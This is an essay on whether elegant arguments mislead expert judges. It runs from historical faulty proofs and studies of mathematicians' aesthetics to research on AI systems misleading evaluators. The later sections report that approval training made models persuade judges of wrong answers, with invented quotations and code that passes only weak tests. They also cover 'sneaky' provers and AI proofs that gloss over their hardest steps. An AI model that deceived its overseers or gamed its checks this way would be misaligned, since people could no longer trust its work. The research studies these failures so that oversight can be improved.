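| Kempe, 1879 | Two exchanges of colour do not interfere | Heawood, after 11 years | True |
| Steiner, 1838 | A best curve exists | Dirichlet, within about 20 years | True |
| Dirichlet's principle, in Riemann's thesis of 1851 | Some function has the least energy | Weierstrass, after 19 years | True under suitable conditions |
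| Lamé, 1847 | Numbers factorise in only one way | Liouville, at the same meeting | True |
| Cauchy, 1821 | One n serves for every x | Abel, after 5 years | False as stated |

In every case except Cauchy's, the conclusion was true and the proof was incomplete. Even Cauchy's theorem becomes true once the missing condition is added, much as Dirichlet's principle does. So the appeal of these arguments may have been a better guide to whether the conclusion was true than to whether the proof was complete. That would help an overseer only if they needed the right answer and not a complete proof.

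But elegance may have had little to do with the conclusions being true. Mathematicians usually try to prove what they already have reason to believe. Nobody had found a solution to Fermat's equation or a map that needed five colours, and heated bodies do settle to a steady temperature. With such evidence, a clumsy and equally incomplete proof would also have had a true conclusion.

Other examples fit the pattern less well. In 1803 Gian Francesco Malfatti claimed to have found the three circles that cover as much of a triangle as possible, but he had assumed how the best circles would be arranged. Mathematicians did not show until 1930 that a different arrangement can cover more, and by 1967 they knew that his is never the best. Several mathematicians published faulty proofs of the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one set of polynomials can undo another. In 2026 Levent Alpöge found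 that the conjecture is false in every dimension above two.

### The computer proof of 1976

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by extending Kempe's plan. Kempe started from the fact that every map contains a country with two, three, four or five borders. He then tried to show, for each of these four kinds of country, that a colouring of the rest of the map can always be extended to it. This works for all of them except the country with five borders. Appel and Haken replaced that country with a long list of larger groups of countries. They used 487 rules to show that every map must contain some group on the list, which meant examining about 10,000 cases by hand. A computer then spent about 1,200 hours checking that colourings can be extended to each of roughly 2,000 groups.

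Wilson describes how many mathematicians reacted badly to the proof. When Haken presented it in Toronto in 1976, one observer expected an ovation but heard polite applause. Mathematicians told him or her they were uneasy about the computer's role and hoped for a much shorter proof. The head of one department would not let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He argued that because they had settled the problem by inappropriate means, no first-rate mathematician would now look for a decent proof. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that the proof did not explain why the theorem is true and made it look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". Appel agreed that clean and elegant proofs would be nicer.

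Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem held. Early in the 1980s people began to say that it contained a serious error, but the worst mistake anyone had found took Haken two weeks to correct. In 1994 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the proof, gave up after a week, and spent a year building their own along the same lines. They had worried most about the part Appel and Haken did by hand, which nobody had independently checked. Their own proof needed only 633 groups and 32 rules. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version based on this newer proof in which a computer program verified every logical step.

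Some of the early distrust was reasonable, since few people could check the work. But much of the dislike had nothing to do with whether the proof was correct. McAllister reports that nearly all mathematicians say they are satisfied that the question is settled, while many keep looking for an argument that would give a deeper reason for the answer. An overseer who took this dislike as a sign of error would have rejected a sound proof.

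Mistakes also affected the two proofs very differently. Before publication, Appel's daughter Laurel checked 700 pages of the working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them misprints. She corrected all but fifty herself, and the rest took five days. If one group of countries did not work, Appel and Haken could usually replace it with others. Kempe's proof had far fewer steps, but one wrong step invalidated it. The calculation that favours short proofs because they have fewer places to go wrong assumes that every error is fatal, which was not true of Appel and Haken's long proof. A proof's unity can even be a weakness if everything in it depends on the same idea.

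### Errors that survived on trust

Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, discovered serious errors in his own published work and tried to explain why nobody had caught them. In a 2014 lecture, *Univalent Foundations*, he described a paper he had written in 1992 and 1993. Several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars and built on it. Voevodsky found that a key lemma was false only in 1999 or 2000, when he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. He replaced the lemma with a weaker and more complicated one that was enough for every application.

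Voevodsky concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author, find it hard to follow, and see that it resembles arguments they know to be correct. His explanation does not mention elegance. His point about resemblance does fit Kempe's proof, whose five-neighbour case looks very much like the correct four-neighbour one. Errors can therefore last for years in inelegant work too, and trust may explain much of what people are tempted to attribute to elegance in the older cases.

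Voevodsky also made an error in which the conclusion itself was false. In 1989 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem, and in 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that it could not be true. Simpson could not say where their proof went wrong, so it was unclear who had made the mistake. Other researchers stopped using the result, but nobody challenged them on it, and Voevodsky kept believing it until 2013.

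Voevodsky also describes a proof that was short because it was wrong. Soon after Spencer Bloch published an influential paper in 1986, Andrei Suslin found an error in the one-paragraph proof of its first lemma. The proof that eventually replaced it took 30 pages of complicated argument.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem is famous because it failed, and the 1976 proof is famous partly because people disliked it. Anyone who collects such examples will find elegant failures and ugly successes, because those combinations are surprising. Estimating how often elegant proofs fail would also require counting the ones that held, and nobody appears to have done that.

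The same failures can support opposite conclusions about elegance, depending on how many elegant proofs there were in total. Suppose five elegant proofs from some period failed, along with 2 per cent of the inelegant ones. If the period produced 1,000 elegant proofs, only 0.5 per cent of them failed and elegance was a good sign. If it produced 50, then 10 per cent failed and elegance was a bad sign.

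A historian could take every proof in some old volumes of a journal, ask mathematicians to rate their elegance without knowing which were later corrected, and compare the ratings with the corrections. But readers are more likely to find errors in proofs that many people read closely. Suppose 2 per cent of elegant proofs and 2 per cent of technical ones are wrong, and that readers eventually find 90 per cent of the errors in the elegant proofs, which many people study and teach, but only 30 per cent of those in the technical ones. The recorded failure rates would be 1.8 and 0.6 per cent, so elegant proofs would seem three times as likely to be wrong as technical ones, although the true rates are equal. To avoid this bias, someone would have to recheck all the proofs with equal care.

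## How mathematicians judge the beauty and validity of proofs

Researchers cannot learn from old proofs how often experts fall for elegant mistakes, but they can ask mathematicians to judge proofs. Some have studied how mathematicians rate a proof's beauty, and others how they decide whether it is valid. If training protects mathematicians against elegant mistakes, they should be able to enjoy a proof without letting the enjoyment affect whether they judge it valid.

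### Eighty adjectives for a proof

Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed. More than half of the participants were doctoral students, and the rest were postdocs or faculty. Each participant rated 80 adjectives, such as "elegant", "dense" and "careless", on a five-point scale for how accurately they described the proof. Inglis and Aberdein then used factor analysis, which finds groups of words whose ratings rise and fall together and treats each group as a sign of one underlying quality. Psychologists had used the same method to reduce the many words for personality to five broad traits.

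They found four dimensions:

- aesthetics ("striking", "ingenious", "beautiful", "elegant")
- intricacy ("dense", "difficult" and, in the opposite direction, "simple")
- utility ("practical", "informative", "useful")
- precision ("careful", "meticulous", "rigorous")

The table shows how closely proofs' ratings for some words correlated with their ratings for "beautiful". A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of ratings rank the proofs identically, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

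| Word | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| elegant | 0.75 |
| enlightening | 0.57 |
| polished | 0.40 |
| precise | 0.28 |
| rigorous | 0.22 |
| accurate | 0.21 |
| minimal | 0.12 |
| simple | 0.08 |
| incomplete | −0.23 |

"Beautiful" and "elegant" were the most closely related pair among the 80 words, so studies of beauty are relevant to elegance. But beauty was almost unrelated to simplicity, and "elegant" correlated with "simple" at only 0.15. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that mathematicians associate beauty with simplicity because simple proofs are easier to remember, and so come to mind first when someone asks for a beautiful one. These low correlations weaken the argument that elegant proofs are more trustworthy because short proofs have fewer steps that could be wrong, since a mathematician who calls a proof beautiful is not necessarily saying that it is short or simple.

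Beauty was also largely separate from precision. Even the correlation of 0.28 with "precise" means that one rating accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the other. The analysis exaggerates the separation a little because Inglis and Aberdein made the four dimensions exactly uncorrelated, though only after finding that the correlations were low. "Polished" was associated with both beauty and precision, so smooth presentation may make a proof seem more careful and more attractive.

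### How far mathematicians agree

The adjective study could not test whether mathematicians agree, because each participant had a different proof in mind. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) gave 112 mathematicians the same proof. It came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection inspired by the mathematician Paul Erdős's joke that God keeps a book of perfect proofs. It proves that if finitely many points do not all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them.

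The proof pairs every line through at least two of the points with each of the points off that line, and picks the pair with the smallest distance between point and line. Suppose the chosen line contains three of the points. Two of the three must lie on the same side of the foot of the perpendicular from the chosen point, though one of them may be at the foot itself. The one nearer the foot is then closer to the line joining the farther one to the chosen point than the chosen point is to its own line, which contradicts the choice of the closest pair.

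Like Steiner's and Dirichlet's arguments, this one relies on the existence of a minimum. The minimum exists here because finitely many points give finitely many distances. The theorem fails for the infinite grid of points with whole-number coordinates, where any line through two points passes through infinitely many others.

The editors of the collection called the proof "simply the best", but 60.4 per cent of the mathematicians rated it below the midpoint for aesthetics and only 31.5 per cent rated it above. Neither research area nor career stage predicted their ratings. The aesthetics score came from four words, "ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking". A reader could well find such a short proof elegant without calling it profound, but the ratings still ranged widely.

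Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2023), in *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?*, suspected that rating scales were hiding agreement, because two people may agree about which of two proofs is more beautiful but have different standards for calling either one striking. They therefore asked 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British undergraduates to choose the more beautiful equation in each of 20 pairs, drawn from a set of 20 equations. The British mathematicians' scores for the equations correlated at 0.85 with the Chinese mathematicians' scores and at 0.78 with the undergraduates'. All three groups ranked Euler's identity, 1 + e^(iπ) = 0, first. In a second study, 31 mathematicians compared eight proofs. They also agreed fairly well (a reliability of 0.64) and ranked Euclid's proof about the primes highest.

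Shorter equations scored higher. Among British mathematicians, ten extra characters lowered an equation's score by nearly a quarter of the whole range. The number of characters in an equation differs from the simplicity of a proof, so this result does not necessarily contradict the adjective study.

The high correlations are between group averages, and averaging over two dozen people cancels much of their individual disagreement. One mathematician's taste may therefore be a poor predictor of another's, although mathematicians as a group have a consistent taste, which is what matters in training for approval.

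### Reputation

Mathematicians may also agree in public because they influence one another. For *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein gave the same proof about points and lines to another 203 mathematicians and analysed 194 responses. They told half of them that it came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*. Participants rated the proof's aesthetics on a scale from 4 to 20. Pure mathematicians who were told the source gave it an average of 12.69, compared with 10.55 for those who were not. Applied mathematicians and statisticians, who are probably less familiar with Erdős's joke behind the book's title, averaged 10.43 when told and 10.81 when not, a difference small enough to be chance.

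Naming the source had no detectable effect on ratings of precision. This is mildly reassuring, because it means that something can make a proof more attractive to experts without making it seem more rigorous. But the proof was sound, and nobody asked the participants to look for mistakes. Rating a proof as "careful" or "meticulous" is also different from deciding to accept it.

Inglis and Aberdein cite a 2009 study by Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, which found that people rate mathematical arguments as more persuasive when they come from a noted mathematician. That fits Jacobi's confidence in Dirichlet and Voevodsky's explanation of how his own errors survived. Deferring to good mathematicians can be reasonable, since they make fewer mistakes, but it means that a reader's confidence in an argument is not an independent check on the author. In a survey of 118 mathematicians, many also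 said that they often trust a journal's review process when they read a published proof.

### Beauty and understanding in Cantor's proof

Rota thought that mathematicians who call a proof beautiful really mean that it is enlightening. If so, readers who understand a proof better should find it more beautiful. Kinnear and Inglis tested this in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?* (2023) with 146 second-year undergraduates, using Cantor's diagonal proof, a standard example of mathematical beauty.

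Cantor's proof shows that no list, even an infinite one, can contain every number between 0 and 1. Given any list of such numbers written as decimals, we can construct a new number that is missing from it. The new number's first digit is 3 if the first number's first digit is 5, and 5 otherwise. Its second digit depends in the same way on the second number's second digit, and so on down the diagonal. The new number therefore differs from every number on the list in at least one digit. Different digits do not always mean different numbers, because some numbers have two decimal forms (0.4999… equals 0.5). But a number made up entirely of 3s and 5s has only one form, so the new number cannot be on the list.

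The students rated the proof and then said how well they understood it. They also took a 12-question comprehension test and wrote a summary of at most 40 words. Doctoral students judged the summaries by comparing them in pairs.

| Measure of understanding | Correlation with aesthetic rating |
|---|---|
| Students' own rating | 0.24 |
| Comprehension test | 0.06 |
| Written summary | −0.02 |

Students' ratings of the proof's beauty rose somewhat with how well they thought they understood it, but not with their scores on two tests of understanding. Poor tests alone don't explain this, since the two sets of scores correlated at 0.62 and students who did well rated the proof as more precise. The result fits Nguyen's account of clarity. In *When a proof feels beautiful (Even if you don't completely understand it)*, Inglis (2026) suggests that a pleasing proof may create a sense of understanding,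 whether or not that sense is accurate. The correlation between beauty and perceived understanding can't show this on its own, because students may instead like a proof more when they feel they understand it.

These students were reading a single proof for the first time, and experts may judge their own understanding better. The students also knew from the instructions that the proof was correct. Overseers can draw a limited lesson from this, that asking readers whether they followed an argument is a poor substitute for testing them on it.

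### How experts check a proof

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, watched eight research mathematicians think aloud as they checked arguments in number theory, which was not their field. The first four arguments, supposedly by students, all claimed to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n, but only one was valid. The mathematicians then read up to four harder arguments, three valid and one that Weber had written with a flaw. Only two of the mathematicians had time for all four.

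The mathematicians sometimes checked a doubtful step by constructing a proof of it, but at other times they argued informally or tried examples. Examples can mislead, since a reader who tested Lamé's assumption about unique factorization on small prime exponents would have found no exception below 23. The mathematicians also checked an argument differently depending on whether its supposed author was a student or a colleague.

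Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, report that Weber's eight mathematicians were unanimous on only two of the first four arguments, even though these were easy. One mathematician dissented on a third argument and two on the fourth. They still did far better than the eight undergraduates who had judged the same four arguments in an earlier study by Annie and John Selden. The undergraduates did no better than chance at first, but improved as the interviewer's questions made them think again.

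People with less training also respond to how an argument looks. Weber describes a 1989 study in which trainee primary teachers accepted flawed arguments laid out in the traditional two columns but rejected valid ones written as paragraphs. In another study, only six of 13 mathematics undergraduates rejected a flawed proof, and only two of those six had a good mathematical reason. Inglis and Alcock mention school pupils who expected teachers to give the best marks to algebraic arguments, even nonsensical ones. An irrelevant equation similarly impressed Eriksson's readers.

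Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and first-year students as they checked short proofs. Students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas. Mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests they were working out why one line followed from the other. According to an account published by Oxford University Press (2016), this difference was especially large where the proof left a justification unstated.

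This is the best evidence that expertise helps people judge whether a proof is complete as well as whether it is valid, because the experts were apparently looking for a reason that was not on the page. But a missing reason between two lines is easier to notice than a missing premise behind the whole argument, such as the one missing from Steiner's proof.

Some of Weber's mathematicians said they first read through a proof to get the big picture, which may be when they pick up what Klowden and Tao call its "smell". However, Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, recorded experts reading whole research papers and found no evidence of skimming. An early impression could still form during careful reading. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found that people's eyes moved in much the same way whether they were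 checking a proof or trying to understand it, so telling experts to check a proof may not much change how they read it.

Experts agree much more about ordinary proofs than about unusual ones. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments were proofs. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that 62 per cent accepted a computer-assisted argument and 39 per cent a purely visual one, while more than 98 per cent agreed about each of the other three. The disagreement was about which methods a proof may use, and is weak evidence of who would catch a hidden mistake. Experts do miss errors. Greiffenhagen, who interviewed 95 editors of mathematics journals, writes that checking a proof is surprisingly difficult and that mathematicians know the published literature contains many mistakes.

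### Beauty ratings and missed errors

The separate ratings of beauty and correctness in the adjective study do not show that beauty has no effect on experts' judgements of validity. The 255 mathematicians hardly ever chose a bad proof to rate. Words such as "crude", "careless" and "flimsy" averaged 1.84 out of 5, compared with 3.14 for the other words. With so few flawed proofs, even a large effect of beauty on error detection would barely appear in the correlations.

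Suppose mathematicians rate 1,000 beautiful proofs and 1,000 plain ones, with 50 flawed proofs in each group. They accept every sound proof, but they also accept 20 of the flawed beautiful proofs and only 10 of the flawed plain ones, so beauty doubles the number of false acceptances. Yet they call 97 per cent of the beautiful proofs and 96 per cent of the plain ones accurate, and the correlation between beauty and perceived accuracy is only about 0.03.

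The weak correlations that Inglis and Aberdein found are also ambiguous. Beautiful proofs may be a little more precise, or their beauty may make them seem so. Mathematicians found proofs less beautiful if they thought them incomplete, but a reader who missed a gap could still find the proof beautiful.

None of these studies varied a proof's elegance and measured how well experts found errors in it. The experiment with the named source changed how beautiful a valid proof seemed, and Weber's interviews included flawed arguments but did not vary their elegance. Johnson and Steinerberger (2019), in *Intuitions about Mathematical Beauty*, deliberately used only correct arguments so that judgements of truth would not interfere with people's sense of beauty. The dot-pattern experiment included wrong answers, but it tested quick guesses about sums. The study of trainee teachers comes closest, since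 the layout of an argument affected whether they accepted it, but layout is only a kind of polish and the trainees were not experts.

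## Whether AI systems make wrong arguments more convincing

The proofs in the studies of mathematicians came from people who were trying to be right. Training for approval instead rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, and researchers can compare what the model writes before and after. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of whether training for approval with human ratings, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), misleads human judges without anyone intending it. Approval rose after training, but correctness hardly changed.

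### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run it on their own test cases.

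Wen and colleagues used automated rewards instead of human ratings during training. For the reading task, they used two models trained to predict human ratings, one on ratings of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

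| Task and source of reward | Judges' error rate, before and after training | False acceptance rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false acceptance rates count only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. Lack of effort does not explain this, since judges of the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it.

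On the reading task, the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained models argued consistently for wrong answers, often with invented quotations or statistics. This consistency is somewhat like unity and is the closest the study comes to elegance, but the evidence for it comes from examples and judges' comments.

After training, wrong programs were less elegant, with fewer helper functions (separate pieces that each do one job) and more tangled logic. Judges could not follow them and relied on simple tests instead, which the programs passed. Distrusting only elegant work would not have helped an overseer catch these programs.

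Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled judges far less often.

### Faults in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of the reading result to faults in the training. The code cut the stories so short that, for about 87 per cent of the questions, the model lacked the text needed to work out the answer. The models that predicted ratings did not receive the story at all. These faults kept the model from learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write convincing answers.

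Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, whereas in the original setup it had fallen. They did this for only one of the three settings and did not repeat the experiment with human judges, so nobody knows whether false acceptances would still have increased.

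The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But Chandna and colleagues say in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. In a reply on the same page, Wen's team argues that many companies also shorten inputs, and that withholding the story imitates judges who have no time to check a long source.

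That reply is a weak defence of the claim that ordinary training has this effect, but it is true of many overseers. The experiment shows what can happen when judges who lack the facts reward a model, though it provides much less evidence about judges who have them.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. After training on human feedback, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48 per cent increase. On questions about politics, weasel words increased by about 9.8 per cent and empty rhetoric by 6.1 per cent. These figures measure the model's language, not whether readers accepted more false claims.

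### Explanations for true and false headlines

Other researchers skip the training and ask a model to argue for something false. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Each person then saw an AI system's verdict and could revise the rating. Some also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. The explanations were either honest or deceptive, and the deceptive ones presented a true statement as false or a false one as true.

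A false verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added 0.32. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one.

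People believed false headlines less (by 0.35 points) when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid, which roughly cancels the increase in belief from an explanation. For true headlines, the difference was too uncertain to count as an effect. The comparison uses only 28 deceptive explanations, and the valid and invalid ones concerned different headlines.

Untrained readers seem to notice when a reason does not support a claim, which is mildly good news. But that check would not catch a valid explanation with a false premise, such as Perron's argument once someone adds the missing premise. Danry and colleagues did not measure elegance, but their honest and deceptive explanations did not differ reliably in length or reading level, so those two features are unlikely to explain the results.

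### Persuasion towards right and wrong quiz answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to a quiz of ten two-option questions. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either a person paid to succeed or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

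| Persuader | Chose the persuader's answer when it was right | Chose the persuader's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% |

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders whether it argued for right or wrong answers, but its advantage was larger for wrong ones. Quiz takers agreed with Claude about 1.9 times as often when it argued for the right answer as when it argued for the wrong one, compared with about 2.4 times for the human persuaders. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence that an answer was right when Claude had argued for it. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent right. With Claude, people got 82.4 per cent right when it argued for the right answer and 55.1 per cent when it argued for the wrong one, an average slightly below the score of those who worked alone.

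In a second experiment, the model DeepSeek v3 outperformed the human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers.

Claude's messages averaged 70 words, compared with 14 for human persuaders, and were harder to read, so ease of reading cannot explain its advantage. When Liu and colleagues tested several features of the wording together, only the density of extreme words such as "completely" and "totally" accounted for a reliable part of the advantage. Length did not, once they included the other features. They did not vary the wording themselves, so the effect may come from something else in Claude's style that accompanies confident words. Confident messages can also be clumsy, so the result does not show that elegance persuades.

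Claude's advantage over the human persuaders also shrank by about one percentage point with each question, from about 13 points at the start, mainly because people became less willing to accept wrong answers from it. People who had stayed at least 80 per cent sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice less afterwards. These people knew enough to catch Claude in an error, but an overseer reading arguments at the edge of human knowledge will have fewer chances to do so.

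### Arguments for and against an answer

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate answers to everyday questions from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4o had written one argument for and one against each answer, and participants saw one or both. The table shows the average rating of right answers minus that of wrong ones.

| Arguments shown | Questions about social situations | Questions about general common sense |
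|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Both | 0.97 | 1.46 |

Every combination of arguments made people worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wrong answers were rated nearly half a point higher when people saw arguments for them, while right answers were rated 0.26 and 0.44 points lower. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious fact is "plausible", readers infer that it is only plausible. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with other participants, so differences between the groups may explain some of the change.

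The same model wrote the arguments on both sides, and Palta and colleagues did not compare elegant arguments with clumsy ones. Their result suggests that an argument can make people worse at a judgement they make well without one. This result may not extend to mathematics, where few people can judge a difficult claim before reading an argument for it.

### First Proof and the 722 manuscripts

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues set AI systems ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not yet published (*First Proof*). OpenAI's and Google's systems together solved about eight, at least in part, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The mathematician Daniel Litt told the magazine that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The models overstated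 the published results they cited, or buried a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Abouzaid said the team had learned how difficult it can be to check the results.

Litt's examples fit Tao's remark that AI has broken the link between bad writing and bad mathematics. But the errors were in tedious calculations, which are the opposite of economical, so elegance had little to do with why they were hard to find.

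In the second round, in June, two or three specialists refereed each solution. *First Proof Second Batch* reports that the referees repeatedly found solutions that gave routine parts "in meticulous detail while glossing over the most difficult steps". Some asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain the result. These gaps make a proof incomplete, and they can easily mislead, because a reader who has just checked three pages of careful detail has some reason to expect the same care on the fourth. The specialists caught many such gaps, but nobody knows how many they missed.

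In the third round, released in October, referees began scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). An incorrect solution could score below zero for correctness, while a blank page or an openly partial result scored zero. A system therefore scores higher by admitting a gap than by disguising it, which is not true when a judge rewards whatever looks most finished.

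OpenAI's release that month was much larger. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). That is about 0.4 per cent, but it counts only errors found within a day. About 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (November 2026), and the rest depend on human checking. A sign error is a local slip that can occur in any proof, elegant or not, so the withdrawals don't show whether elegance misled anyone.

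### A proof from "The Book"

AI systems also write proofs that are correct and elegant. In spring 2026 Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro an Erdős problem that had been unsolved for 60 years. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that earlier attempts had started from Erdős's own probabilistic framing. The model took a different route and found a correct proof less than a page long. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, called it a "Book Proof", after the book in Erdős's joke.

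This proof is economical and unified as well as polished, so it is better evidence about elegance than any of the persuasion experiments. It shows that elegant AI arguments can be right, which is consistent with the view that people mistake ease for truth. Lichtman praised the proof after reading it, and he did not have to rely on its elegance because an expert can check a page completely. But a single success, like the famous historical proofs, does not show how often elegant arguments are right.

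### Training for checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

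They then trained two models in alternation. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger model, the prover, wrote solutions in either a helpful or a sneaky role. Its reward was highest for correct solutions that convinced the verifier in the helpful role, and for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier in the sneaky role. They then retrained the verifier on a mixture that included the new solutions, so a trick that had worked in one round was less likely to work in the next.

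Human judges became faster and more accurate on the helpful solutions as the training rounds went on, although only the small verifier had judged them during training. The judges became less accurate on the sneaky solutions, whose errors had changed from obvious mistakes to single subtle ones. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the test with sneaky solutions was a pilot with design flaws.

Unlike the model in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the helpful prover received little reward for being convincing and wrong. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded convincingness alone, some provers' accuracy fell below 20 per cent. The method therefore needs problems with known answers, at least during training.

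Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check also lowers its accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover solved about 60 per cent of the problems, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only on correctness. They divide the work between a solver, trained only to be right, and a translator, which rewrites the solver's work in a checkable form and keeps its answer. In their experiment with small models, the solver got 57.0 per cent of the problems right and the translator 56.9 per cent, while a model trained by a method similar to Kirchner's got 22.3 per cent.

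Kim and Lee noticed that the translated solutions became shorter and more structured over the rounds. The training penalised convincing errors, so on the view that selection matters, this economy should be informative. But they did not test the solutions on people. The translator also passes on the solver's mistakes, and this solver was wrong 43 per cent of the time. To discourage the translator from making wrong answers persuasive, Kim and Lee reversed part of its reward whenever the solver's answer was wrong, which again requires knowing the correct answers.

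*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may misjudge even a check prescribed in advance, and that an honest model may fail to answer a fair question adequately. Guarantees that assume a reliable checker therefore do not apply to human checkers.

A mechanical checker removes the influence of style. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains models to write their reasoning for a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The model can prove a conclusion by adding its opposite to the assumptions and having the solver find a contradiction. But the model still has to translate the problem from ordinary language, and a bad translation can make the check worthless. If the assumptions already contradict one another, the solver will find a contradiction whatever the conclusion is. Perron's argument would pass if the translation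 included the premise that a largest integer exists.

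## Whether debate protects human judges

An opponent could defeat Perron's argument by asking for proof that a largest integer exists. Debate gives the judge such an opponent, so it should be especially useful against incomplete arguments. But the judge still has to see why the objection matters. Dirichlet, for example, told Steiner that his proof about the circle was incomplete and failed to convince him.

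### The case for debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through debates made up of short statements, in which the judge rewards the system that gave the most useful true information. The proposal depends on the claim that in these debates "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They gave reasons to believe this, but said that only experiments could settle it for any particular setting.

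One of their examples is about counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. Under the rules, she must say how many are in each half of the range, and she answers four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows the second figure is too high and challenges it. Alice splits that range too, giving one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the last figure, and after two more rounds Alice has to say that 15 is prime. The judge may not be able to count primes, but can see that 15 is 3 × 5. Each challenge halves the range, so 20 challenges are enough for a range of a million. If Alice were honest and gave the correct counts, no challenge would expose an error.

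The judge in this example reads only one branch of a large argument. So if debate works, an overseer can accept a long argument without reading all of it, and has less reason to rely on the argument's elegance.

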